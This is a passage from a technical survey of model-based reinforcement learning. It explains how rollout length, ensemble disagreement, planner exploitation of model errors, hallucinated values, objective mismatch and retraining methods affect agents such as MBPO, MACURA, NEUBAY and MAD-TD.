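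Frequent replanning helps more when mistakes are easy to undo, as when a car drifts slightly towards the edge of its lane. Lutter and colleagues used MPC without a value function, so their plans had to be long. On four of their five simulated tasks, planning with learned models still earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator. The training data probably helped. It came from several stages of another agent's training on the same task and included good trajectories, so the models were trained on many of the states that good plans visit.

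A policy trained on rollouts doesn't get this regular correction. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of world-model safety that such a policy can keep the biases it learned from predicted experience, even if it never uses the model once deployed. Rollout length therefore affects what the policy learns, not just the quality of one plan.

### Many short rollouts from real states

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced, became the standard case for short rollouts. It alternates between four steps:

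1. Act in the real environment with the current policy and store what happens.
2. Fit the dynamics model to all the stored data.
3. Pick stored states at random and roll out the current policy for $k$ steps from each.
4. Update the policy on the predicted steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), an established model-free algorithm.

These are called branched rollouts because each one branches off a real trajectory. A 1,000-step task no longer needs a 1,000-step rollout, since real experience supplies starting states from late in the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this separation of rollout length from task length as the main difference from earlier methods, and traces the idea to Sutton's Dyna. With $k = 1$, the branching scheme is essentially Dyna's.

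Janner and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's real return, which simplifies to

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi + 2\epsilon_\pi + k\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)\right].$$

- $\eta[\pi]$ is the expected discounted reward of the policy $\pi$ in the real environment, and $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$ is its counterpart under the branching scheme.
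- $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step.
- $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data.
- $\epsilon_m$ is the model's expected one-step error, also in total variation, on states that the data-collecting policy visits. It refers to the time step at which this error is largest.

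The first term in the brackets comes from starting in states that an older policy reached. It shrinks as $k$ grows, because the new policy controls more of the trajectory. The second term doesn't depend on $k$. The last term comes from using the model, and it grows with every step.

Increasing the rollout length from $k$ to $k+1$ lowers the bound's first term by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and raises its last term by $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$. The increase is always at least twice the decrease, even if the model makes no error on the data-collecting policy's states. So the bound is best at $k = 0$, where the agent doesn't use the model.

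The culprit is the $2\epsilon_\pi$ in the last term. It assumes that the model could be completely wrong wherever the new policy leads to unfamiliar states. Janner and colleagues tested how wrong it really becomes. They trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error along the way. The error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. They therefore estimate the error on the new policy's states as

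$$\epsilon_{m'} \approx \epsilon_m + \epsilon_\pi \frac{d\epsilon_{m'}}{d\epsilon_\pi},$$

with a measured slope, and prove a second bound in which the bracket becomes

$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_{m'}.$$

Now an extra step improves the bound whenever $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best rollout length is 69 steps if $\epsilon_{m'} = 0.05$, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more. Whether the model is worth using therefore depends on how well it generalises, which has to be measured.

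I wouldn't use this formula to set the rollout length. In the 69-step example, the bound allows the real return to fall short by 1,690 times $r_{\max}$, even though no policy's return can exceed 100 times $r_{\max}$. Janner and colleagues also measured the slope against a different policy distance than the one in the theorem. They treated the result as motivation for short rollouts and chose the lengths by experiment.

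In the 2019 experiments, on simulated robots with tasks of 1,000 steps, MBPO performed about as well as the best model-free methods but learned much faster. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it needed 300,000 real steps to match SAC's performance after 3 million. Updating SAC as often as MBPO, but without predicted data, made it learn only marginally faster, so the model contributed to the speedup.

They also compared rollout lengths on Hopper, a one-legged robot:

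| Rollout length | Result on Hopper |
|---|---|
| 1 throughout | Much of the benefit |
| Rising from 1 to 15 during training | Best |
| 200 | Worse than shorter rollouts, although the model was accurate enough to predict that far |
| 500 | Too inaccurate to learn from |

The 200-step result suggests that drift wasn't the only problem with long rollouts.

MBPO's success also depended on the tasks. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested it with unchanged settings on 15 tasks from a different benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite, and it failed to improve the policy at all on six of them. MBPO without its predicted data is SAC, so the paper attributes the failures to that data. Retuning might have helped, but needing to retune for similar tasks would make MBPO less convenient than the original results suggested.

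### What disagreement between models can show

MBPO and most later methods use a probabilistic ensemble, which is a set of networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. The networks start from different random weights and often train on different samples of the data. Each network's variance represents randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind. The differences between their means represent uncertainty from lack of data, because the training data constrains the networks only in familiar states.

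A simple rule is to stop a rollout when the standard deviation of the means exceeds a threshold. Suppose five networks predict a cart's position in metres, and the threshold is 0.05:

| Step | Predictions | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.02, 0.99, 1.01, 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 1.10, 1.14, 1.07, 1.12, 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 1.20, 1.30, 1.10, 1.25, 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.071 |

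The rule keeps the first two predictions and discards the third. A method could instead keep all three and weight each by the inverse of its squared disagreement, which would give the third about 15% of the weight of the second. STEVE, a method from 2018, applies a similar idea to whole rollouts of different lengths.

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. If we write the error of network $i$ as $b + d_i$, where $b$ is the shared part, the spread between networks depends only on the $d_i$. Suppose all the recordings come from a dry floor and the floor is now wet, so the cart slides to 1.40 at the first step. The networks still predict about 1.00 and their disagreement is still 0.014, but the error is about 0.40. Using a hundred networks instead of five wouldn't help, because averaging reduces only the individual errors $d_i$.

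The networks in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they are usually trained on the same recordings, with the same inputs and design. In Talvitie's Mini-Golf, for instance, every model with neighbourhoods of 7 by 3 pixels lacks the information needed to predict the bounce, so an ensemble of them could all predict the same stray pixel. Disagreement can still help rank predictions, as it did in Singh's tests on the four-legged robot, but low disagreement doesn't guarantee a small error.

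### Setting the length state by state

A fixed rollout length is the same for every starting state, even though the model may be accurate for fifty steps from one state and for two from another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduced MACURA, which replaces MBPO's schedule with a rule that stops each rollout once the networks' predicted distributions differ by more than a threshold $\kappa$.

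The threshold adapts during training. Many rollouts start in parallel from real states, and MACURA records the 95th percentile of the disagreement after their first step. It sets the threshold to the average of this value over all rounds so far, multiplied by a factor $\xi$ that the user chooses for each task. The first steps from real states are meant to show how much disagreement is normal. MACURA also caps rollouts at 10 steps, because small errors can add up even if every step passes the test.

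MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robots, with the clearest gains on Ant and a humanoid, and often ended up better than SAC. Some of the advantage came from exploration, because in the main comparison MACURA added noise to the actions it took in the environment and MBPO did not. Without that noise, MACURA did much worse on the humanoid. Setting $\xi$ too low made the rollouts more cautious but destabilised learning. The developers suspect that very strict limits on rollouts leave too narrow a range of data, which the value function overfits.

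Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) proposed a successor, Infoprop, in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It makes two changes, one of which is to how the rollout moves forward. MBPO and MACURA pick one network at random for every step, so disagreement between the networks adds artificial randomness to the trajectory. If the environment's own noise has a variance of 0.01 and the networks' means have a variance of 0.03, the predicted states have a variance of 0.04, which makes their standard deviation twice what it should be. Infoprop estimates the two sources of variance separately and keeps only the environment's noise.

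The other change is a running total. Infoprop measures how much information about the real trajectory each step loses to model error, and stops the rollout in either of two cases:

- The loss in a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of losses on real data.
- The total loss exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile, which is roughly what a hundred of the model's most certain steps would lose.

Infoprop uses this total instead of MACURA's 10-step cap. In a comparison on Hopper, MBPO's rollouts ran for 11 steps and MACURA's for at most 10, while Infoprop's ran for up to 100 and still matched the real data more closely. Infoprop learned at least as well as MACURA on several tasks, but its training was unstable on the humanoid, so better predicted data was not enough for stable learning. Infoprop's developers mainly blame overfitting in the value function, but also note that long rollouts can change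 the training data abruptly, especially early on.

Both methods rely on assumptions that rule out large shared errors. MACURA assumes that each network has enough capacity to represent the real dynamics, and Infoprop assumes that the shared bias is negligible wherever the rollouts go.

The same stopping rule can also control the rollouts used to train a model. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a model of a four-legged robot on its own rollouts and stopped them when five prediction heads disagreed too much. Rollouts had to last at least 4 steps and could last at most 32. They became longer as training went on, without a hand-written schedule:

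| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after a warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive rule used 72% fewer rollout steps than training with a fixed length of 32. It was slightly worse than a fixed length of 8 over 32 steps but clearly better over 160. A stricter threshold did better than looser ones, which suggests that long training rollouts help little while the model is still poor.

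### The case for long rollouts

In offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset is fixed, the usual advice has been to combine short rollouts with a penalty for unfamiliar states or actions. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) dropped both in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY, routinely uses rollouts of hundreds of steps.

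Their main argument is about the value function. A short rollout soon ends in a state whose value the agent has to estimate, and offline agents tend to overestimate values outside the data. The next update then builds on that estimate. If each update over $n$ steps adds an error of $b$, the error settles where $e = b + \gamma^n e$, which gives

$$e = \frac{b}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $b = 0.1$, the final error is 10 for one-step updates, about 1 for ten steps and 0.16 for a hundred. This assumes that $b$ stays the same as rollouts get longer. In practice, model error adds to $b$, so long rollouts help only if the predicted rewards stay reasonably accurate.

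NEUBAY treats its ensemble of 100 networks as 100 possible versions of the environment. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and uses one randomly chosen network throughout. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to recognise which version it is in and adapt. A rollout continues until the episode ends or the disagreement between networks exceeds a threshold, which by default is the highest disagreement on any recorded state and action. In 21 of 23 tasks that can last 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

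Ni and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, set at lower percentiles of the disagreement on the recorded data. At the 90th percentile, a tenth of the recorded pairs would themselves stop a rollout. If a rollout met such pairs at random, it would last about ten steps on average. These are the mean scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Threshold | D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | NeoRL locomotion (9) | Robot hand (3) | Ant in a maze (4) |
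|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recorded disagreement | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

(The last two columns exclude tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.) Where the strict thresholds made performance collapse, the estimated values were far above the policies' actual returns, as expected from the argument.

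NEUBAY's long rollouts depended on layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size at every step. Without it, predicted states on a simulated running task began to diverge after about 10 steps. The rescaling limits how far the state can move in one step, so its distance from the start can grow at most linearly with the number of steps, though the predictions can still be wrong.

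The threshold experiment shows that short rollouts fail in NEUBAY, which has no penalty to control overestimation. It doesn't show that long rollouts beat short ones in general. The best method with explicit caution averaged 83.6 on the D4RL datasets and 73.3 on NeoRL, compared with 80.1 and 64.7 for NEUBAY. NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of them. As is common in this field, the team chose two settings per dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which someone with only offline data couldn't do.

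Long rollouts and caution can also work together. A small penalty for disagreement left NEUBAY's D4RL average almost unchanged, at 80.4, while a strong one lowered it to 57.4. On one Hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so long rollouts alone had not been enough there.

### Why the results differ

The methods differ in more than the number of steps:

| Method | Real data during training | Rollout length | What ends a rollout |
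|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | Yes | 1 to 15 on Hopper | A fixed schedule |
| MACURA | Yes | Up to 10 | Disagreement at one step, or the cap |
| Infoprop | Yes | Up to 100 | Loss at one step or in total |
| NEUBAY | No | Often hundreds | Disagreement at one step |
| Park and colleagues' chunk model | No | 100, in ten chunks | A fixed length |

Access to new real data is probably the most important difference. If MBPO's value function overrates an action, the policy will soon try it in the real environment, and the lower-than-expected reward will correct the estimate. An offline agent never gets that correction, so $e_V$ can stay large. By the condition at the start of this section, a larger $e_V$ justifies a longer rollout despite the added model error.

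The stopping rule also matters, because Janner and colleagues' 200-step rollouts all had the same length, even when they started where the model was poor, while NEUBAY's rollouts run long only where the networks' predictions continue to agree. An online agent also trains its first models on very little data, whereas an offline agent can fit its model to the whole dataset before the first rollout.

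Ensemble size explains less of the difference. With 5 networks instead of 100, NEUBAY's D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 65.9, a much smaller drop than strict thresholds caused. Memory made little difference on the locomotion tasks, where the policy without it scored 75.8 on D4RL and did slightly better than the original on NeoRL. In the maze, however, removing memory reduced the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

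The data also has to cover enough of the environment. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. The maze datasets were especially hard because they combine narrow coverage with frequent contact between the robot's feet and the ground, and give rewards only at the goal. NEUBAY averaged 28.8 across the six maze datasets, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based alternative.

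Even within one offline method, the best horizon can depend on how people or agents produced the recordings. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared rollout horizons of 5, 10 and 20 steps:

| Dataset | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant walking to goals in a large maze | 88.2% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Robot arm playing with household objects | 95.8% | 93.2% | 87.2% |
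| Robot arm playing with a puzzle | 65.2% | 93.0% | 26.2% |

In the maze, longer horizons mainly sped up learning and hardly changed the final success rates. On the puzzle, increasing the horizon from 10 steps to 20 reduced successes by about 72%. It is therefore risky to assume that a horizon that works well on one dataset will suit another, although the comparison doesn't separate model error from other effects of a longer horizon.

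## Why does planning seek out the model's errors, and what reduces this?

Even with a well-chosen rollout length, a plan can turn out much worse than the model's average error suggests, because the planner compares many action sequences and executes the one with the highest predicted reward. A sequence can rank highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward, and the predicted reward alone doesn't show which.

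Suppose every plan is really worth 10. The model's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is therefore right on average, but the planner acts only on the highest estimate:

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 10 |
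| 1,000 | 13.2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 13.9 | 10 |

If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average overestimate for the best of $N$ plans is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This bound grows slowly with the number of plans but in direct proportion to $\sigma$, which compounding error increases. If a longer rollout doubles $\sigma$, the overestimate for 100 plans rises from 2.5 to 5.0 times the original $\sigma$, which is more than the overestimate for 10,000 plans without the doubling.

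So far the overestimate does no harm, because all the plans are equally good. The harm comes when the errors change which plan looks best. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 10 and the model predicts it exactly. The planner also considers unfamiliar plans that are each worth 8, with the same random errors as before:

| Unfamiliar plans | Chance of choosing one of them | Average true value of the choice |
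|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 90% | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 8.0 |

Searching harder makes the result worse, a problem researchers call model exploitation. In real models, similar plans tend to share errors, so a thousand plans may provide far fewer than a thousand separate chances for an error that makes a plan look better than it is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies, by analogy with reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a flawed reward without doing what its designers wanted.

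The overestimate and the harm are linked. Write $J$ for the true value of a plan, $\hat J$ for the model's estimate, $a^*$ for the best plan and $\hat a$ for the chosen one. The planner chose $\hat a$, so $\hat J(\hat a)$ is at least $\hat J(a^*)$. If the model is unbiased, $\hat J(a^*)$ is $J(a^*)$ on average, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\hat a) - J(\hat a)\big] \;\ge\; J(a^*) - \mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat a)\big].$$

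The expected overestimate is therefore at least as large as the expected loss from choosing the wrong plan, which is 1.8 with 100 unfamiliar plans. *SAFER* (2026) applies this result, known in decision analysis as the optimizer's curse, to planning for self-driving cars. It adds that the overestimated plans are typically those the training data don't cover.

### Search and gradients

Planners differ in how they search for the best action sequence. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws a few hundred sequences at random, rolls each one out, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch around them. Gradient-based planning starts from a single sequence and uses the model's derivatives to adjust all its actions at once, in the direction that most improves the predicted outcome. Researchers use much the same method to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network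 fail.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the effect in a latent world model. Their planner tries to bring the last predicted latent state $\hat z_H$ close to the encoding of a goal image, $z_{\text{goal}}$. They also ran each plan in the simulator and encoded the state $s_H$ where it really ended. The gap between the two distances is

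$$\Delta = \|e(s_H) - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2 - \|\hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2.$$

A large positive gap means the plan works in the model but not in the simulator. On 50 unseen trajectories in a maze, the gap grew during gradient-based planning. The predicted distance to the goal fell while the true distance did not. With CEM there was practically no gap.

That doesn't make search safe in general. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that any optimiser can exploit the model if it concentrates on sequences where the model's error is favourable. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested how often CEM and a related search method end in adversarial plans on published latent world models. In one comparison, the rates were 7–52%, and clipping the actions lowered them to 1–37%.

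Some failures that look like model error come from poor search. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner with the same model, cost function and computing budget would have avoided it. Its improved version of CEM succeeded more often than the planners released with the models in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

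### Values that no experience corrects

Exploitation can also happen while an agent is learning values from predicted transitions, as in Dyna. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. For a predicted reward $\hat r$ and next state $\hat s'$, the agent moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$\hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\hat s', a').$$

If the agent can never reach $\hat s'$, that state's value depends only on how the estimates were initialised and how the network generalises. Jafferjee and colleagues proposed in 2020 that this is a major reason for Dyna's failures. Their hallucinated value hypothesis, as Aminmansour and colleagues state it in a later version of the work, is that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states makes it harder to learn a good policy.

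The test environment, Borderworld, was a 42-by-42 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the centre and a border that the agent couldn't enter. The model's only error was to predict that the agent could move into the border. All value estimates started at 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a step into the border looks worth 0.9, whereas walking 20 steps to the goal is worth about 0.14. The agent therefore heads for the border, and because it never gets in, it never corrects its estimate of the border's value.

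The test compared several versions of Dyna, some with an ordinary model that predicts the next state and others with a predecessor model that predicts the previous one. With a predecessor model, the agent can start from a real state, roll backwards, and update the values of the simulated earlier states towards the real state's value. Over 250,000 steps and 30 runs, the three versions that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states soon stopped improving. The two versions tested in detail that avoided such updates collected far more reward. Maps of the learned values showed the false values spreading inwards from the border.

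Borderworld was designed to produce this failure, so tests with learned models on three standard tasks are more informative. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the same three versions did worse than Q-learning, the model-free algorithm they build on. Multi-step backward rollouts did best. On Cartpole, however, two of the three versions beat Q-learning. The results also don't completely isolate the effect of hallucinated values. A version that takes only one step backwards avoids them too, yet it did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, probably because it spreads reward information too slowly.

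Backward models have the added difficulty that their correct predictions change as the policy improves. If two states lead to the same next state, which of them is the likelier predecessor depends on which one the policy visits more. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this by training the models on data from a fixed policy. In a separate test where the models kept learning, some of the backward versions got much worse.

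### Rejecting impossible targets

Another way to keep hallucinated values out is to discard predicted states that the agent can't reach. The 2020 work showed that this helps if an oracle identifies them. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, replaced the oracle with a network that learns how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. If $D(s,a,g)$ is the number of steps to a target $g$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state, training moves the estimate towards

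$$1 + D(s', a', g),$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action. The second term is 0 if $s'$ is the target, and infinite if the episode ends there without reaching it. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps. When Dyna predicts a next state that the network considers unlikely to be one step away, the agent skips the update.

A network trained only on targets the agent has reached gets no examples of impossible ones, so Zhao and colleagues took half the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator's own proposals. The targets from other episodes help with states that are real but no longer reachable. In their main test game, for example, an agent that has picked up a sword can't drop it, so every state without the sword is out of reach for the rest of the episode.

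Rejection significantly improved Dyna's performance in that game. It also helped two other planners that use generated states as subgoals. They became less likely to pursue impossible subgoals and performed better on unfamiliar tasks. These tests used small grid worlds, though, where the researchers could compute exactly which states are reachable. The method checks only reachability, so it would not catch a wrong reward predicted for a reachable state.

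### Why a more accurate model can plan worse

Standard training penalizes an error of a given size equally wherever it occurs in the data, but some errors affect planning far more than others. Suppose a robot has to cross a narrow bridge with 2 cm to spare on each side, and the bridge makes up 1% of the test data. One model is off by 5 cm on the bridge and 0.1 cm everywhere else, for an average error of about 0.15 cm. Another is off by 0.5 cm everywhere. The first model is more than three times as accurate on average, but only the second stays within the 2 cm margin on the bridge and gets the robot across.

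Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training maximises the likelihood of the next state, while the planner maximises reward, and improving one needn't improve the other. They trained 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, and compared each model's one-step likelihood with the reward it led to under model predictive control. Reward was somewhat related to likelihood on expert trajectories, but showed no clear trend with likelihood on data from the whole range of states. This suggests that accuracy matters mostly in the states a good controller visits.

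They also tried to build a model that predicts well but leads to poor plans. Starting from a cart-pole model that gave a reward of 176, they searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that such models exist close to good ones. Because the search was deliberate, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

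One response is to give more weight to the states that matter. Lambert and colleagues reduced the weight of each training example exponentially with its distance from an expert trajectory. This helped with small datasets, but results became more variable with larger ones. Models trained only on data very close to the expert trajectory did worse, because the controller strayed into states where they were of little use. The method also requires a near-optimal trajectory in advance, which is usually what the planner is meant to find.

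Later methods change the training objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy together on a single lower bound on expected reward. They note that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, review 46 papers with such remedies. Many of these methods train the model to predict the right values instead of the right states, much as MuZero does.

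Wei and colleagues also describe an argument for ordinary one-step training. In principle, it extracts all the information in the data about the dynamics, and a planner that fully accounted for the remaining uncertainty would choose the best policy. But tracking that uncertainty is generally infeasible. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) considers specialising a model for one policy tolerable for a single task but a serious weakness when the environment changes.

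### Collecting data where the planner goes

If planning leads to states where the model is wrong, the most direct remedy is to go there and record what really happens. This is the idea behind DAgger for dynamics models, the loop that Hallucinated DAgger-MC and the control version of Data as Demonstrator build on. Ross and Bagnell first analyse what goes wrong without it, when an engineer collects exploration data once, fits a model and computes a policy $\hat\pi$. They measure performance by the expected total cost $J$, so lower is better. Compared with any other policy $\pi'$,

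$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{oc}} + \frac{c^{\hat\pi} + c^{\pi'}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the model's average error on the exploration data, measured as the total difference in next-state probabilities. The term $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is how far $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi'$ within the model, and $C$ is the range of costs in one step. The important term, $c^{\pi}$, is the largest ratio of how often a policy $\pi$ visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the exploration data.

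Suppose an icy corner makes up 0.1% of the exploration data, and the computed policy spends half its time there. Then $c^{\hat\pi}$ is at least 500. Even if the model were completely wrong about the corner, an error of 2 on this scale, the corner would add only 0.002 to the average error. If the model also underestimates the cost of driving there, the planner is more likely to choose it. Ross and Bagnell expect this worst case to be likely in practice.

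Their loop works as follows:

1. Compute a good policy for the current model.
2. Collect new transitions from the real system, half from the exploration distribution and half by running the current policy.
3. Add them to all the earlier data, fit a new model and repeat.

If the planner finds a false shortcut, the policy tries it on the real system, and the next model is trained on the result. For the best policy in the sequence, the bound becomes

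$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{\text{oc}} + c^{\pi'}\,\frac{\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\bar\epsilon_{\text{model}} + \bar\epsilon_{\text{regret}}\big).$$

The factor $c^{\hat\pi}$ no longer appears, because half the data now come from the learned policies. The term $\bar\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the lowest average error any single model in the class achieves on all the collected data, and $\bar\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ goes to zero with a no-regret learner. So the loop either finds a good policy or shows that no model in the class fits the data. Without the loop, a model can fit its data well and still produce a bad policy.

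The exploration half of the data is essential too. In tests on a simulated helicopter, an earlier method that used an expert's flights only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell's loop learned to hover with each of three kinds of exploration data, whereas a model fitted only once worked with just one of them. The loop also eventually outperformed the expert controller.

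Even with perfect exploration ($c^{\pi'} = 1$), $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, the guarantee allows an extra cost of 9.9 for a model error of only 0.001, when the largest possible total is 100. The guarantee holds for the best policy in the sequence or a random mixture of the policies, but not in general for the last one. The loop also corrects a dangerous mistake only after a policy has made it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real helicopter.

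### Retraining for gradient-based planning

Agrawal and colleagues tried the same idea on gradient-based planning, with less encouraging results. They retrained DINO-WM, a latent world model with a frozen image encoder, in two ways.

Online World Modeling uses the planner to compute actions that should lead from the start of a recorded trajectory to its end. It then runs those actions in the simulator and adds the resulting states to the training data. This is close to Ross and Bagnell's loop, but without separate exploration data in each round.

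Adversarial World Modeling uses only the original recordings. For each training pair, it looks for small changes $\delta_z$ to the latent state and $\delta_a$ to the action that make the prediction as wrong as possible, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \big\|\hat f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

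Limiting the size of each change keeps the altered input close to the original. As in hallucinated replay, the training target isn't what the real system would do from the altered input. The aim here is to make the prediction vary smoothly with the actions, so that following the gradient no longer leads to a spurious optimum.

These are the results over 50 trials per task. The first four rows are success rates, and the last two are similarity scores out of 100 for how closely a robot arm arranged the material as requested:

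| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online retraining | Gradient, adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Ball in a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Passing through a door in a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Arranging rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |
| Arranging small particles | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |

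Adversarial retraining brought gradient-based planning level with CEM or above it on five of the six tasks, and close to it on the sixth. Some of the leads are small, such as 98% against 92% in the maze, a difference of three trials. Gradient-based planning also used the retrained model while CEM used the original, so the comparison doesn't show that gradient-based planning is better than CEM on the same model.

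The gain in speed is clearer. Agrawal and colleagues report that gradient-based planning achieved these results in 10% of the time CEM took. With their settings, CEM evaluates 9,000 rollouts for each plan, while gradient-based planning takes 100 gradient steps on a single rollout. On the block-pushing task, computing a plan took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes with gradients, and from a few minutes to over half an hour with CEM.

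Online retraining helped only in the maze. It didn't reduce the gap between model and simulator, and it left the planning objective about as rough as before. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that covering more states is not enough for gradient-based planning. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose theorem assumes a no-regret learner and a planner that solves each planning problem well. A large network may not meet the first condition, and a rough objective may keep the planner from meeting the second.

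Adversarial retraining also has limits. On the wall task, large changes to the latent state could significantly lower the success rate, perhaps because they altered what the state represented. The method also helped less with another latent model, LeWorldModel, whose success rate rose from 72% to 82% on block pushing and from 74% to 80% on the wall task. In a seventh test, on recordings of human movement, retraining reduced the error in planned body poses over longer horizons. The method has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

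Other researchers restrict the planner and leave the model unchanged. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) blocks gradients through the model's state inputs and keeps only those through the actions, so the optimiser can't exploit the model's brittle response to small changes in state. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses world models mainly to evaluate plans that another component proposes. Evaluating ten plausible plans is much safer than searching through thousands, by the arithmetic at the start of this section, but the planner can miss a good plan if the other component doesn't propose it.

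### A small share of predicted data

Model-free agents have a similar problem, and a model can help to solve it. They learn $Q$ from stored experience, but each update also uses the estimated value of the action that the current policy would take next. The agent may never have tried that action in that state, so no recorded outcome corrects the estimate. The policy also keeps changing to favour the actions with the highest estimates. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing et al., 2024) describes this as a quasi-adversarial search for overestimated values. The problem gets worse when the agent makes many updates per real step, which is otherwise a good way to learn from little data.

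MAD-TD replaces 5% of the real data in each training batch with model predictions. To generate them, it takes a stored state, uses the current policy to choose an action, and has the model predict the reward and the next latent state. It never rolls the model out for more than this one step.

The main tests used the simulated dog and humanoid tasks, the hardest in the DeepMind Control Suite. Without the predicted data, performance on the dog tasks stagnated or fell as the number of updates per step rose from 1 to 16. With it, performance improved or held steady, and the early overestimation of values disappeared. MAD-TD roughly matched or outperformed strong existing methods, including TD-MPC2. Almost all of the benefit disappeared when the model predicted the results of random actions instead of the policy's own, so the extra data helped only where the policy was exploiting the value estimates.

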